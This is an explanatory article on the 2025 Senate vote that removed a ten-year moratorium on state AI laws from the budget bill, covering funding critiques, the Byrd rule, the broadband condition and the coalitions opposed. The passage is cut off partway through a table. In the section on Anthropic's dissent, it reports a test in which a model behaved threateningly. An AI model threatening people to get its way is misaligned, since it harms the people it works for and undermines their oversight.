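# The 99-1 Senate vote against a moratorium on state AI laws, and what it shows about AI safety advocates' political standing

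## The claim that AI safety had become a political liability

On 1 July 2025 the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete from President Trump's main budget bill a provision that would have halted the enforcement of state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for up to ten years. The White House's technology advisers supported this moratorium, and it was a top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included organizations mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, which many observers by that summer thought had become a political liability. Does the vote show that those observers were wrong?

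### Who the safety advocates were

Safety advocates are organizations mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass harm because someone misuses it (to make a biological weapon, say) or because people lose control of it. The groups active in Washington in early 2025 mostly wanted to impose duties on the developers of the most capable models, such as writing safety plans, undergoing outside audits and protecting employees who report problems. Few were asking for a halt to AI development.

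Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation in late 2023. Its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* describes the group as bipartisan and lists present harms and national security among its concerns, alongside emerging risks. The group takes no money from for-profit corporations. Its donors include the Omidyar Network, established by eBay's founder, and Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation general support* reports a grant of $3 million over two years.

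Encode started as a youth organization. It later assembled a coalition of family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers, which Zershaaneh Qureshi calls "unlikely" in the introduction to a podcast interview with Encode's founder. Encode refuses corporate money. Its supporters include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both large funders of work on catastrophic risk, and foundations with no special interest in the subject, such as Archewell.

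Critics attacked the funding behind AI safety, particularly Open Philanthropy's. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization is close to effective altruism, a movement that the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded to encourage donors to use data and reason to do the most good possible. Some of its members concluded that preventing human extinction should take priority over nearer problems, and that AI was likely enough to cause extinction to deserve a great deal of money. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) recounts how the movement grew fast until 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its biggest donors, collapsed.

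"Doomer" is older internet slang for someone with a bleak view of the future. In AI politics it means a person who thinks AI might kill everyone, though opponents use it far more loosely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who does think AI might kill everyone, complained in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode* (2025) that the hosts of the All-In podcast also applied the word to people worried about jobs or AI ethics.

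Critics attacked the funders from two directions, with complaints that had little in common. In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a nonprofit it had helped to create. The critics in that article wanted more AI regulation, but of a different kind. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would crowd out rules on biased or inaccurate systems already in use. She also feared that licences for advanced AI would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, which had financial and personal ties to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman answered that rules on the most advanced models would burden those companies most.

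By mid-2025 the louder complaint came from the right. While Congress was considering the moratorium, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned Republicans about "'Effective Altruist' billionaires with a long history of funding left-wing causes" (quoted by Mowshowitz). In November 2025, after the vote, Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and put its spending at $1 billion.

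The groups do share donors, and they disclose the funding, but the evidence that they form a single coordinated operation is much weaker. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose map of the field contains hundreds of separate entities that do not all want the same policies. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, also told Roytburg that most people who fear AI are thinking of cheating, bias and job loss. If he is right, most of the public's fear is not about the dangers the donors are accused of promoting.

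### The evidence by mid-2025

Members of both parties had once listened to AI safety advocates. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licences for advanced AI, and Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, said that expert testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The mood changed within about a year. In Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that colleagues had become "much more realistic" and did not expect "an army of evil robots".

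The best-remembered defeat came next, in California. Senate Bill 1047, by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, with a new state board to oversee them. Developers would also have needed the ability to switch off models under their control (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Much of the technology industry fought the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they feared for the state's "innovation economy". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that even Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded developer, offered only hedged support. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

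Newsom's stated reasons for the veto are weak evidence that AI safety had become a political liability. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, so it would cover a large model doing something trivial but miss a small one used in a dangerous setting. He also wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. If he had thought this position would hurt him politically, he could have rejected the bill without endorsing it. Veto messages are polite documents, though, and the AI Now Institute attributes the decision to immense pressure. If that is right, the veto shows the industry's lobbying strength in a state where many of the leading companies have their headquarters, but not what voters thought. Three of the bill's supporters, the Center for AI Safety Action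 Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) and promised to keep working on safety legislation.

The next setback came from the federal government. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance addressed an international AI summit in Paris, the successor to a 2023 meeting that had "safety" in its title. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", he said near the start, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future and, in a passage reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. On 20 February, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government*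 (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the US AI Safety Institute, a young government office for testing and guidance, in its mass firings of probationary employees. The institute's staff had not been invited to the Paris summit.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, read the speech more mildly. In *Emergency blog post* he suggested that Vance might accept very light rules if they aimed only at the most extreme risks and large companies did not capture them. Brundage admitted that he had inferred this, mainly by eliminating the risks Vance had dismissed. If he was right, the speech left some room for the concern that safety advocates cared about most.

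The fullest argument came from Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy. He had already suggested, in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), that the political opening after ChatGPT's release was too small for the ambitions of groups concerned with advanced AI. On 17 February 2025, six days after Vance spoke, he published *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*. He wrote as a friendly critic. In 2023, he argued, safety advocates succeeded because they were the first people to explain AI to politicians who knew that they did not understand it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, was his main example. By 2025 politicians believed they understood AI well enough, and any aide could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Safety advocates would now have to compete by ordinary political means, and Leicht thought they were badly equipped for it:

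- **Public support.** People tell pollsters that they favour safety rules, but they do not rank the subject among their priorities. Opponents can attach their case to things that voters do rank, such as growth and American strength.
- **A party.** Safety was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", yet Democrats had not campaigned on it and barely protested at Vance's speech.
- **Quiet bipartisanship.** Some laws pass with votes from both parties because nobody is paying attention, a process with the nickname "Secret Congress". That works for cheap policies. Safety rules looked costly, so either party had a reason to drag them into the open and attack them.

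Leicht also warned that giving AI safety a new name without changing its agenda would fail, because officials would recognize the old agenda. He advised safety advocates to refuse "poisoned wins", in which he included broad state AI bills and another fight like the one over SB 1047. Groups that defended state AI laws a few months later were doing something close to what he had advised against, so the moratorium fight is a test of that advice as well as of his claim that AI safety had become a political liability.

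His diagnosis about voters is narrower than the slogan people made of it. He wrote that safety was "no vote winner yet", but a position that wins no votes may not lose any either. The evidence was also mixed before the Senate acted. In June 2025, Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* described growing nervousness on the right about what might go wrong.

### Three meanings of "toxic"

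Something is politically toxic if it hurts politicians who adopt it or work with its advocates. Calling AI safety toxic could mean that politicians lose votes by supporting it, that people lose access to policymakers when they are labeled AI safety advocates, or that including those advocates damages a coalition's reputation. People often conflated these claims, although each could be true without the others.

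If the position itself is a liability, so that supporting binding rules against catastrophic risk loses votes, we would expect members of Congress to avoid the argument even when it would help them. Sponsors would cut it from their bills to gain support, and opponents would want it on the record so that they could campaign against it. Members who championed it anyway would suffer in a primary or lose donors. If the claim is false, we would expect members with competitive seats to make the argument themselves and come to no harm. Silence is hard to interpret, because a senator may say nothing about catastrophic risk either because it is dangerous to her or because nobody in her state has asked. Leicht's remarks about priorities favour the second explanation. To confirm the claim, we would need to find somebody who was harmed politically by making the argument.

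The label claim is that the words "AI safety" themselves hurt a proposal's chances. If so, the same proposal should do better under another name, and officials should rename things without changing their contents. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MLex's *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* found little change in the office's work and took the new name as a sign of Republican aversion to the word "safety". *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) instead saw a change in what the government wanted from AI. If that is right, the institute is a poor example of the label claim, because its substance changed along with its name. A new name may also make no difference, either because the old one was harmless or because,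 as Leicht expected, everyone still recognizes an agenda they dislike. The label claim would fail in both cases, but only the first would be good news for safety advocates.

The liability could also lie with the safety groups and their donors, whatever policy they support. If association with them taints a coalition, we would expect allies to keep them off joint letters, opponents to talk about who funded an argument instead of answering it, and members to leave once a connection comes out. If it doesn't, safety groups should be able to sign openly beside conservatives and children's advocates, and revelations about funding should change nobody's position. The AI Now Institute says that Republicans were targeting groups that favoured rules like those in SB 1047, and cites an investigation of an AI nonprofit that Senator Ted Cruz opened in April 2025. That shows Cruz and Sacks thought the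 groups were a weak point, but not that anyone left a coalition because of them. Critics later charged, in a passage in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, that the movement had retained Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". Groups with a tainted reputation would do that, but so would any other lobby while Republicans control Washington.

Suppose a safety group persuades a Republican senator that states should be free to demand safety plans from AI developers until Congress acts. She makes the argument on the Senate floor, almost in the group's own words, but she calls it "accountability for Big Tech" and leaves the group out of her press release. Anyone counting endorsements would conclude that the group had failed, although its argument is now in the Congressional Record. She evidently does not think the position will hurt her. The problem was the messenger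 if she would have cited the same argument from a conservative think tank, or the label if she would have named the group on condition that it dropped the word "safety". Most of the evidence that would settle this is private, so the public record will tend to understate a group's influence whenever the label or the messenger is politically damaging and the position is not.

### Striking a provision and enacting one

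The Senate voted to delete a provision. The stated purpose of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) was "To strike the section relating to support for artificial intelligence". The amendment put no duty on any AI developer. A senator could support it because she wanted strict federal rules, because she thought Washington should leave states alone, or because she disliked the provision's use of broadband money as leverage, and these senators did not have to agree about anything else. To enact a safety law, a majority (in the Senate, usually the 60 members needed to end debate) must agree on one text and answer for its costs.

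Senators could agree to delete the moratorium while disagreeing about much else. In the same session, they then passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, defended "good state consumer protection laws" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Her examples were robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles, none of which are catastrophic risks in the safety advocates' sense.

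So all three toxicity claims could be true despite the 99-1 vote, if enough senators had other reasons for voting as they did. The vote does count against an extreme version of the messenger claim, that safety groups drive everyone else away just by joining a measure's opponents. Votes to enact AI safety laws are harder to explain by other motives. The clearest ones have come from the states, where California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both aimed at developers of the most capable models, became law after the Senate vote.

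## The moratorium's text and its route from the House to the Senate

The idea of a moratorium appears to have come from Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He proposed a "learning period moratorium" on R Street's website on 29 May 2024 and took the idea to Congress's Joint Economic Committee six days later. In his written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Thierer, 2024), he asked Congress to hold off on new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes, and to override burdensome state rules that conflicted with national policy. The moratorium Congress took up a year later restrained only the states, while his would also have restrained the federal government.

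Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress usually puts a federal standard in their place, and a bipartisan House task force floated that approach for AI in December 2024. Two months later, its Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, said "We can't preempt something with nothing", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. He later championed a provision that would have preempted state AI laws with little or no federal standard to replace them.

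When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI plans in early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all requested some form of preemption. TechNet, a trade group that includes most of the large AI companies, suggested a narrower moratorium than the House's, on state laws about developing frontier models (the most capable ones) until national standards existed. That would have blocked the laws safety advocates wanted and left most other state AI laws in place. The House moratorium was much broader, which gave many people with no interest in frontier models a reason to oppose it.

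It is unclear who turned the idea into bill text. An anonymous consultant to the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that technology companies had coordinated the effort to discourage states from passing more laws. An anonymous lobbyist called it a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz and said larger companies worried about looking greedy.

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the moratorium's text on 11 May 2025. Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* recounts that an amendment to remove the provision failed. The committee approved it on 14 May, and the House passed the whole budget bill by a single vote on 22 May.

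### What the House text would have stopped

Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have barred states and their political subdivisions for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The definition of automated decision systems covered any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision, which would include an ordinary credit-scoring formula.

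The main exemption was for a "generally applicable law", meaning one that does not single out AI. A state could have kept enforcing a ban on lending discrimination that applies whether a lender relies on a loan officer, a spreadsheet or an AI system, but not a rule requiring impact assessments only from lenders that use AI. The House text also exempted laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy, reasonable fees that treated AI like comparable technology, and, after a late change in the Rules Committee, provisions that carry criminal penalties.

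The drafting left it unclear how much these exemptions protected. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer 2025), a guide by two supporters, lists them as separate ways for a law to survive, but the bill joined its conditions on a law's purpose, requirements and fees with "and". Read literally, the bill exempted an anti-discrimination law only if that law's main purpose was also to help AI spread. A court might well have avoided that result by finding that such a law does not "regulate" AI, but states would have had to litigate to find out.

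The exemption was close to useless to safety advocates, however a court read it. A legislature can rewrite a law against AI fraud as a law against all fraud, but it cannot easily broaden a duty to write safety plans for frontier models, because there is no comparable technology for the law to cover.

### The laws at risk

States considered 635 AI bills in 2024, according to Reason (2025). MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* counts 99 AI laws passed that year. States passed another 61 by mid-May 2025. Not all of these laws regulate AI in the moratorium's sense. The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the ban would block at least 200 laws. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) repeats that figure and gives examples ranging from bans on deepfakes to rules for autonomous vehicles. The law firm Goodwin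 (2025) adds more than 1,000 bills then before state legislatures. That number overstates the stakes, since only about one bill in six became law in 2024.

Colorado's AI law was an obvious target of the moratorium. Among other things, it requires companies to keep hiring data so that they can show they did not discriminate. Utah required businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with generative AI. Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed a broad AI law on 22 June 2025. The Texas Tribune (2025) pointed out that the law would probably jeopardize the state's share of the money that Texas senator Ted Cruz was by then attaching to the moratorium.

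Unlike these three laws, New York's RAISE Act is mainly about catastrophic risk. It passed both chambers of the state legislature in June with bipartisan support. Supporters of the moratorium made such bills a large part of their argument. Frazier and Thierer, for example, used the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois proposal, with their reporting duties and outside audits, to illustrate the burden of a patchwork of state laws.

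### The supporters' case

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the push for the moratorium in the Senate. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, backed it from the administration. Obsolete cites Financial Times reporting that a lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was also pushing for it. Microsoft, however, had not mentioned preemption in its comments to the administration a few months earlier. Manufacturers, retailers, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and conservative groups such as the Club for Growth also supported the moratorium.

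Supporters of the moratorium mainly argued that a company selling software nationally might have to follow fifty sets of AI rules, which a start-up can afford less easily than Google can. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, complained of having to comply on "a paper-thin budget", in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Several groups added that a pause would give Congress time to write national rules.

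Cruz put more weight on China. In a one-page Senate Commerce Committee summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, his staff warned that America risked "ceding its dominance" unless Congress acted soon. They also argued that every American deserves a voice in shaping AI, so a single state should not set the rules for the whole country.

Critics replied that state AI laws differ but rarely conflict. Obsolete asked supporters for examples of laws with incompatible requirements. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, answered that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI, but he gave no example of a conflict. Even without conflicts, though, companies typically follow the strictest rule that applies to them, as Obsolete observes, so one large state can set the rules for everybody, which was Cruz's complaint. The supporters' argument about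 China is weaker, because China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does and its companies were catching up anyway.

Obernolte himself raised the harder objection, that Congress would be preempting state laws without putting federal rules in their place. Frazier and Thierer answered that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply to AI, and that Congress had cleared away state rules before without replacing them. In 1978, for example, it barred states from regulating airline fares and routes while it deregulated the industry. That is a real precedent, but airlines remained subject to federal safety regulation, and developers of frontier models were under no equivalent regulation.

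### Getting past the Byrd rule

Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and Republicans held 53 seats. They put the moratorium in the budget bill because reconciliation lets such a bill pass by simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, however, any senator may object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to some other goal. If the objection is sound, keeping the provision takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply.

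The House's flat ban looked likely to fail under the Byrd rule. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) explains that the rule permits a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. The House bill included $500 million for modernizing the Commerce Department's computers, but that spending did not depend on the ban. So on 5 June Cruz released a version that made the moratorium a condition of money from BEAD, the federal program of about $42 billion for extending high-speed internet to places that lack it. He also added $500 million to the program for AI infrastructure. A state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could now count as a necessary condition of federal spending.

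The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted this on 21 June, which few people had expected. Vance and Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, had both predicted that the moratorium would fall. Jason Van Beek, a former aide to the Senate majority leader who was lobbying against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, told Obsolete that he was "shocked".

MacDonough's advice made the 99-1 vote possible. It protected the moratorium from the 60-vote requirement, but senators could still delete the provision by simple majority in the vote-a-rama, the long run of rapid amendment votes before the Senate passes a reconciliation bill. If she had ruled the other way, one Democrat could have raised an objection, and the moratorium would almost certainly have been removed without any senator having to take a position on state AI laws.

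### The price of the broadband link

Tying the moratorium to broadband funding satisfied the Byrd rule, but it also gave people a reason to oppose the moratorium that had nothing to do with AI. The Commerce Department had already committed BEAD's $42.45 billion to the states. Under the 5 June text, the department could "deobligate", or take back, grants to any state that did not comply with the moratorium. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the text in full. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported new questions about the provision within a day.

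Cruz insisted that only the new $500 million was at stake, and that states could decline it. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said this was wrong. She used the example of Utah in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* (Cantwell). Utah had $317 million in BEAD money that it had not yet passed on to broadband companies. By her reading, the state would have to stop enforcing its AI disclosure law before it could spend any of that money, even if it never asked for more.

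In *The AI Moratorium*, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI agreed with Cruz that the condition itself applied only to new money, but found that the power to take grants back had no such limit. A state that accepted a little of the $500 million and then broke the moratorium, even by accident, could lose its entire BEAD grant. They also thought AI companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its AI laws.

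The threat was much larger for some states than others. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts from BEAD, but Obsolete calculates that the money equals 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. Rural states, many of them Republican, had the most to lose. But not everyone in the broadband business objected. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for internet and network companies, praised Cruz for joining two goals it considered inseparable.

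On 26 June MacDonough reopened her decision. She advised Cruz to rewrite the provision, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. She then cleared the new text, which confined the risk to states that took some of the new money.

| | House, 22 May | Senate, 5 June | Senate, narrowed in late June |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Ten years | Ten years | Ten years |
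| **Laws covered** | State and local laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | The same | The same, in states that take the new money |
| **Exemptions** | Laws that ease AI deployment; generally applicable laws that treat comparable technology alike; reasonable fees; criminal provisions | Laws that ease AI deployment; generally applicable laws, "such as a body of common law" (rules that judges develop case by case); reasonable fees | By Cruz's account, all technology-neutral laws, including those on consumer protection, privacy and child safety |
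| **Penalty** | None; the state law simply becomes unenforceable | No further BEAD money, and possible loss of existing grants | No share of the new $500 million; a state that takes it and breaks the terms also risks its existing grant |

By this point the provision no longer matched the argument for it. Supporters wanted one set of rules for the country and, above all, to stop California and New York from writing them. A voluntary program would have bound states that needed the money but let rich states turn it down. The most likely outcome was a new patchwork of state rules in which the strictest states kept their own.

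If every Democrat voted to strike the moratorium, opponents would need only four Republicans. They were still trying to secure every Democratic vote, which Obsolete thought they would probably do. They also feared that, even if they had the votes, the majority leader, John Thune, would put the provision back in a final package of amendments and dare his party to vote against it. Cruz was still looking for Republican votes, and on 29 June he agreed to cut the pause to five years.

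## Who opposed the moratorium, and for what stated reasons

The moratorium's opponents had been writing to Congress for about six weeks by the time Cruz agreed to cut it to five years. They included Republican governors, unions, evangelical leaders and one of the leading AI companies. Most wrote about children, deepfakes, jobs or the rights of states. Hardly any mentioned catastrophic risk, and even the safety advocates seldom brought it up in public.

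### State officials

Republican governors were probably the hardest opponents for Cruz to dismiss. On 27 June, seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Thune and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, to take the moratorium out of the bill. They praised the rest of the bill and endorsed Trump's goal of AI dominance, but did not want Congress to undo laws their states had already passed. Arkansas, for example, had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people and written copyright rules for generative AI. The governors did not mention broadband, although one of them, Greg Gianforte, led Montana, which had a lot of BEAD money at stake.

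They wrote that people would be at risk until "basic rules ensuring safety and fairness" took effect, but the rules they described covered copyright, explicit images, the use of a person's likeness, and telling consumers when they are dealing with AI. They did not mention weapons or loss of human control.

Forty state attorneys general had already written against the moratorium in May. By Obsolete's account, they wanted to save laws on AI-generated explicit material, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. They called the problems these laws address "known harms", in a passage that the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats reprinted in their list *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. An argument based on known harms leaves out catastrophic risk, because the catastrophe has not happened.

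On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all fifty states (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) sent their own letter. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* quotes their complaint about "the long absence of federal action" on privacy and social media. They had waited years for Congress to deal with those issues and did not want to wait again for AI. They wrote about online threats to young people, scams against the elderly and the difficulties facing workers and artists. Pluribus News reported that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had spent five years at Google, told a meeting of state lawmakers that a decade is "a lifetime in technology".

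Some Republican legislators wanted federal rules as well. Angela Paxton, a state senator in Texas, wrote to her US senators, Cruz and Cornyn, opposing the moratorium. She told AP she favoured a limited federal law on national security and interstate commerce, which would leave states free to handle whatever affected their own residents.

One exception was a state senator from New York, the home of the RAISE Act, who wrote in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* that voters worried about "even catastrophic risks". The senator listed these last, after data misuse, bias, surveillance and impersonation.

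### Civil society, unions and churches

Demand Progress, a group that campaigns on technology policy, gathered more than 140 organizations against the moratorium within days of the House committee's vote. The signatories of Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), dated 19 May, ranged from the Innocence Project and Greenpeace USA to the national association of school superintendents. They also included two AI safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, is a prominent critic of effective altruism. Her institute was evidently willing to sign alongside safety groups, though that does not make them close partners.

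The coalition wrote mainly about AI in hiring, housing, health care and lending, and about chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves. It mentioned catastrophic risk only in a vague phrase about "unpredictable safety risks" and in a sentence on future abuses, which listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and "the production of biological weapons" after rents and civil rights. Demand Progress kept the clause about biological weapons word for word in its 25 June letter to the Senate and added a complaint about "budgetary blackmail" through the broadband program.

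Common Sense Media, which rates films, games and apps for families, led a separate coalition of children's advocates with Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. Seventy-seven groups signed the first letter, which Common Sense Media (2025) published on 21 May, and the number had passed 140 by 28 June (Encode AI, 2025). The groups argued that the moratorium would block state bills on sexualized AI companions, the algorithms that choose what children see on social media, and whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection is one of the main things safety advocates want from frontier-model laws, because employees of an AI developer may be the only people who know about a dangerous model. The groups did not explain this, and a reader could easily take whistleblower protection as another safeguard for children.

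Unions opposed the moratorium because of AI's effects on work. On 18 June the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, wrote to senators together with 32 national labor organizations, according to NYC CLC's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*. The AFL-CIO (2025) objected to employers using AI to watch workers and fire them, to automated manipulation of prices and wages, and to "dangerous experimentation with AI-enabled automation systems". The last phrase is the closest the unions came to the safety advocates' concerns, but in a letter about workplaces it more likely refers to machines such as driverless trucks. The NewsGuild-CWA (2025), which represents journalists, added that it did not oppose the use of AI.

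Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters, was more useful for reaching Republicans because he had spoken at their national convention in 2024. In a letter to Congress on 25 June, he called the moratorium "a give-away to Big Tech companies" (Godoy, 2025, *Teamsters president urges Congress to scrap AI state law ban*). In a Fox News article the same day, he blamed the provision on lobbying by companies that were already using AI to eliminate jobs (O'Brien, 2025, *'Big, beautiful' bill could give a free pass for Big Tech*).

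The religious opposition came mainly from the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders who wrote against the moratorium on 23 June. The signatories included an imam at Duke University, the directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, and Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. They appealed to human dignity and to the principle that the people closest to a community know best what it needs. They wrote "We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it", and did not warn of disaster. They asked for protection for children, workers and victims of fake intimate images, and called the broadband condition "coercion".

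### Conservatives in Washington

A consultant who advised the opponents told Obsolete that some Republican lawmakers, like Josh Hawley, objected to special treatment for large technology companies, while others cared about states' rights. Hawley said the provision "better be out", according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. He and Rand Paul, a libertarian from Kentucky, reportedly signed a letter asking Thune to remove the provision, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee delivered it to Thune on 26 June.

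Ron Johnson of Wisconsin objected to the moratorium on states' rights grounds. "Let the states experiment", he told The Hill. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of the large technology companies, included the remark in a collection of conservative objections. But Johnson also said he did not want a federal standard yet. If he meant it, safety advocates would lose him as an ally when they proposed national rules for AI developers.

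The Heritage Foundation, probably the best-known conservative think tank, and its advocacy arm also opposed the provision. In a statement reprinted by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, Heritage accused Congress of overriding "legitimate state efforts to curb Big Tech's worst abuses" without providing any federal safeguards. Two Heritage scholars, Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025), criticized the power to take back broadband grants in *Senate’s Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*, published on 26 June. Daniel Cochrane told AP that conservatives agreed on the goal of beating China but had "different prescriptions".

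Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, opposed the moratorium for reasons that few people on the left shared. According to the Tech Oversight Project, he argued on Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast that it would let AI companies ignore laws in Florida and Texas that make it harder to censor conservatives. He also expected AI to ruin conservative news sites that depend on advertising. His slogan was "AI amnesty", and he later used Bannon's show to urge its audience to call lawmakers.

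Marjorie Taylor Greene, the Georgia congresswoman, used the most striking language about AI itself. In early June she announced that she would not vote for "the development of Skynet and the rise of the machines". Skynet is the AI in the *Terminator* films that tries to exterminate humanity. In the same sentence she objected to "destroying federalism", and in another, which Transformer also quotes, to the seizure of private land to connect the future Skynet. This is hardly an argument about catastrophic risk in the safety advocates' sense, but it isn't purely a joke either. She also wrote, in a post that AP quotes, that "We have no idea" what AI might be able to do within a decade, and that tying the states' hands in the meantime was potentially dangerous. Safety advocates make much the same argument.

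### Anthropic's dissent

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed the moratorium in a New York Times essay on 5 June. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he asked Congress to require AI companies to disclose more about their models, and that he described a test in which Anthropic's newest model behaved threateningly. Such behavior is a small example of the loss of control that worries safety advocates.

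Amodei argued mainly that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year moratorium. He thought AI systems could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). The moratorium would therefore stop states from regulating AI when they might most urgently need to. He sympathized with companies that wanted simpler rules, but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" while there was no clear plan for a federal response.

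Anthropic's opposition broke with the rest of the industry and, to some extent, with its own trade group, TechNet, which had asked for a narrower moratorium. Anthropic's comments to the administration earlier in 2025 had not mentioned preemption. Now it was lobbying against the moratorium as well as writing about it, and the White House was annoyed, according to Transformer.

### How often the opponents mentioned catastrophic risk

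The table puts the main statements in order of date. All of them are from 2025.

| Opponent | Date | Signatories | Main stated reason | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | May | 40 | States could no longer prevent "known harms" | Not among the harms they listed |
| Demand Progress coalition | 19 May; 25 June | More than 140 organizations | Civil rights, consumer protection, accountability | One clause, on cyberattacks and biological weapons |
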